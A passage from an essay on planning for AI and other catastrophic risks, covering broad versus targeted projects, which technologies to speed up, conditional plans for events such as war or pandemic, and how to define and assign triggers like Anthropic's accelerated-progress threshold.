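Some actions help whichever event comes first. Better computer security makes it harder to steal AI models now and emulated people later, and it might slow an AI system that tried to spread. Crisis communication helps keep AI accidents and ordinary military incidents from escalating, and it could stop some smaller wars from drawing in great powers.

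A project that helps a little whatever order events come in can be worse than one that helps a lot in only one order. Suppose a broad project removes 2 units of risk in every case, while a narrow one removes 5 units if advanced AI arrives before any other great upheaval and none otherwise. The narrow project removes more risk on average if the chance of AI arriving first is above 40%.

That seems to weaken the case for breadth, because non-AI disasters probably won't come first. Even over thirty years, there is a 79% chance of no great-power war. The stronger case for breadth is that AI may transform the economy, or the way people make decisions, before AGI exists. Forethought argues that people today have an advantage in working on those early changes, because nobody can go back to do that work later, while AI may eventually supply huge amounts of labour for the later problems. Early changes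 are also easier to predict. This is a good argument for starting with early problems if there is a gap between them and the later ones, but there may be almost no gap if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

They think AI companies aren't on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. If more time is the only thing that helps, spreading effort across many risks looks like a mistake.

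But Lifland and colleagues prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and that agreement depends on relations between the United States and China. Someone who cares only about AI therefore still has a strong reason to work on reducing great-power tension. They have a much weaker reason to work on clean indoor air, at least if advanced AI is close.

How much a planner should concentrate on one risk also depends on who is planning. A research group of ten people would cover five risks badly, so it should choose one where it has unusual skill. A government can't ignore pandemics just because one of its offices is worried about AI. Large funders are in between, and should mostly give where the next dollar does the most good.

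### Choosing which technologies to speed up

The same budget could also fund differential technological development. Forethought considers a sudden intelligence explosion in an otherwise unchanged world unusually dangerous, and suggests making it less likely by speeding up other uses of AI first. It particularly favours tools that help people understand events and coordinate, because these could help with everything that follows.

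It is hard to predict what effects a tool will have once everyone can use it. Software that helps diplomats find a compromise could also help a general find an opponent's weak point. Tools that warn people about manipulation might also teach manipulators what works. Even a purely helpful application brings in revenue that the company whose model runs it may spend on building more powerful AI. A funder who pays for an application so that it is ready before superintelligence could therefore cause superintelligence to arrive sooner.

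A useful test for a technology is whether a government would be content for its rival to have it too. Air filters pass easily, as do methods for checking whether an AI system is hiding its aims. A better way of tracking submarines fails, even if its inventors meant it for arms control. Tools for finding flaws in software are harder to judge, because defenders can repair the flaws but attackers can exploit them first. Giving defenders access some months early would help only if they used the time to install repairs.

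A second question is whether the technology would arrive anyway. AI companies already have good commercial reasons to make assistants that summarise documents, so a grant for another one achieves little. A system that helps two hostile governments check each other's data centres wouldn't make much money, so it is less likely to be built without a grant. Probably few technologies pass both tests, and funders should expect to misjudge some of them, so it makes sense to fund these projects in stages, with a review before each payment.

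### What to do if something else comes first

A conditional plan sets out in advance what to do after a particular event. The table gives a starting point for five cases.

| What happens first | Signs to watch | First steps | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war or blockade of Taiwan | Troop and ship movements, evacuated embassies, suspended AI talks | Keep the AI incident channel open and reserve chips for safety tests | New treaties |
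| Severe pandemic | Unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage, clusters of unexplained illness | Give approved researchers temporary access to less restricted models | Permanent changes to AI safeguards |
| Emulation breakthrough | A model that predicts a fish larva's brain activity from its scan alone | Draft laws on copying, theft and deletion, and review spillovers to AI | Extra help for displaced workers, unless emulations undercut AI |
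| Sharp acceleration in AI research | Independent estimates of AI's contribution, success on week-long research tasks | Seek a joint pause and move staff to work that helps within months | Projects that need years |
| No advanced AI by 2035 | Little progress on long, messy tasks despite more computing | Move money towards outside risks and human enhancement | Emergency measures that assume AI is close |

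In a war, the AI safety office would lose influence just as armies wanted to deploy new systems quickly, so it should agree with the defence ministry beforehand on which tests to require, however urgent the need. If the war also cut off the supply of chips, officials would need a second plan for when the supply returned. They could require developers to report their first large training runs after the shortage, because a sudden jump in ability would be most likely then.

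The main purpose of a pandemic plan is to keep people working. Each office that oversees AI needs named deputies, secure ways to meet remotely, and a list of duties it can drop. Emergency access to biological AI models should expire automatically, for example after 90 days, so that officials have to justify renewing it.

A breakthrough in brain emulation calls for less haste, because a human emulation would probably still be many years away unless AI were speeding up the research. Predicting an animal's activity from the structure of its brain would be a reason to act, but a video of a virtual fly playing a game isn't.

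These events could also happen together. A blockade could follow a pandemic, or faster AI progress could cause a diplomatic crisis that leads to war. Planners can test whether two plans would work at the same time by running both in one exercise and looking for people or equipment that both rely on.

### Triggers and the people responsible for them

A trigger is a measurement or event that starts a conditional plan. Anthropic's published safety policy contains something close to one. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress that is twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that is plausibly due to AI automating the work. In a stock-market filing in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

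METR's estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic also holds most of the relevant evidence and would face the consequences of declaring the threshold crossed. It would be better to name an outside evaluator whose estimate will decide this, and to start preparing at a lower figure such as 1.5.

Plans can use forecasts as triggers when events are hard to measure directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, so a government office could cheaply get a fresh estimate of the chance of war every day. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. So an office can use AI forecasts to notice that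 war has become more likely, but it shouldn't yet rely on them to decide which response would reduce AI risk.

Because most warnings of war will be false alarms, the first response should require few resources, such as testing the incident channel and recalling key staff from leave. Steps that require more can wait until war looks more likely.

Each trigger also needs a particular official responsible for checking it, a deputy, and an agreed list of actions they may take without further permission. If the plan is only that "the government should monitor the situation", each department may assume in a crisis that another one is watching.

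Planners should review their timelines every three months, and immediately after a trigger. The AI Futures Project changed its timelines between August and November, which shows how quickly an annual plan can go out of date. But rebuilding the whole budget after every forecast would ruin projects that need steady funding, such as training inspectors or improving ventilation. Keeping perhaps a fifth of the budget uncommitted would let a funder respond to new evidence without cancelling these projects.

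### Signs of a bad plan

thezvi gives two signs of a bad plan for AI. One is that it needs more time than a fast 2027 would allow, and the other is that it has no fallback if the crucial events don't happen in 2027. Any plan built around one fixed date will have one of these faults. A plan for 2050 may be far too late, while a group that spends its whole reserve on 2027 may have no money or credibility left in 2028.

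Vague wording is another bad sign. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee points out, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether it came true. The same report has a better rule for predictions with several parts, counting them as correct only if every part comes true, including the hard ones. A trigger needs to be defined that precisely before anyone has a reason to argue that it hasn't been met.

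Planners should also check whether an event would cut off the resources they need to respond to it. An office can't order spare chips from Taiwan once a blockade has begun, and finding a building where negotiators can meet safely is harder during a pandemic.
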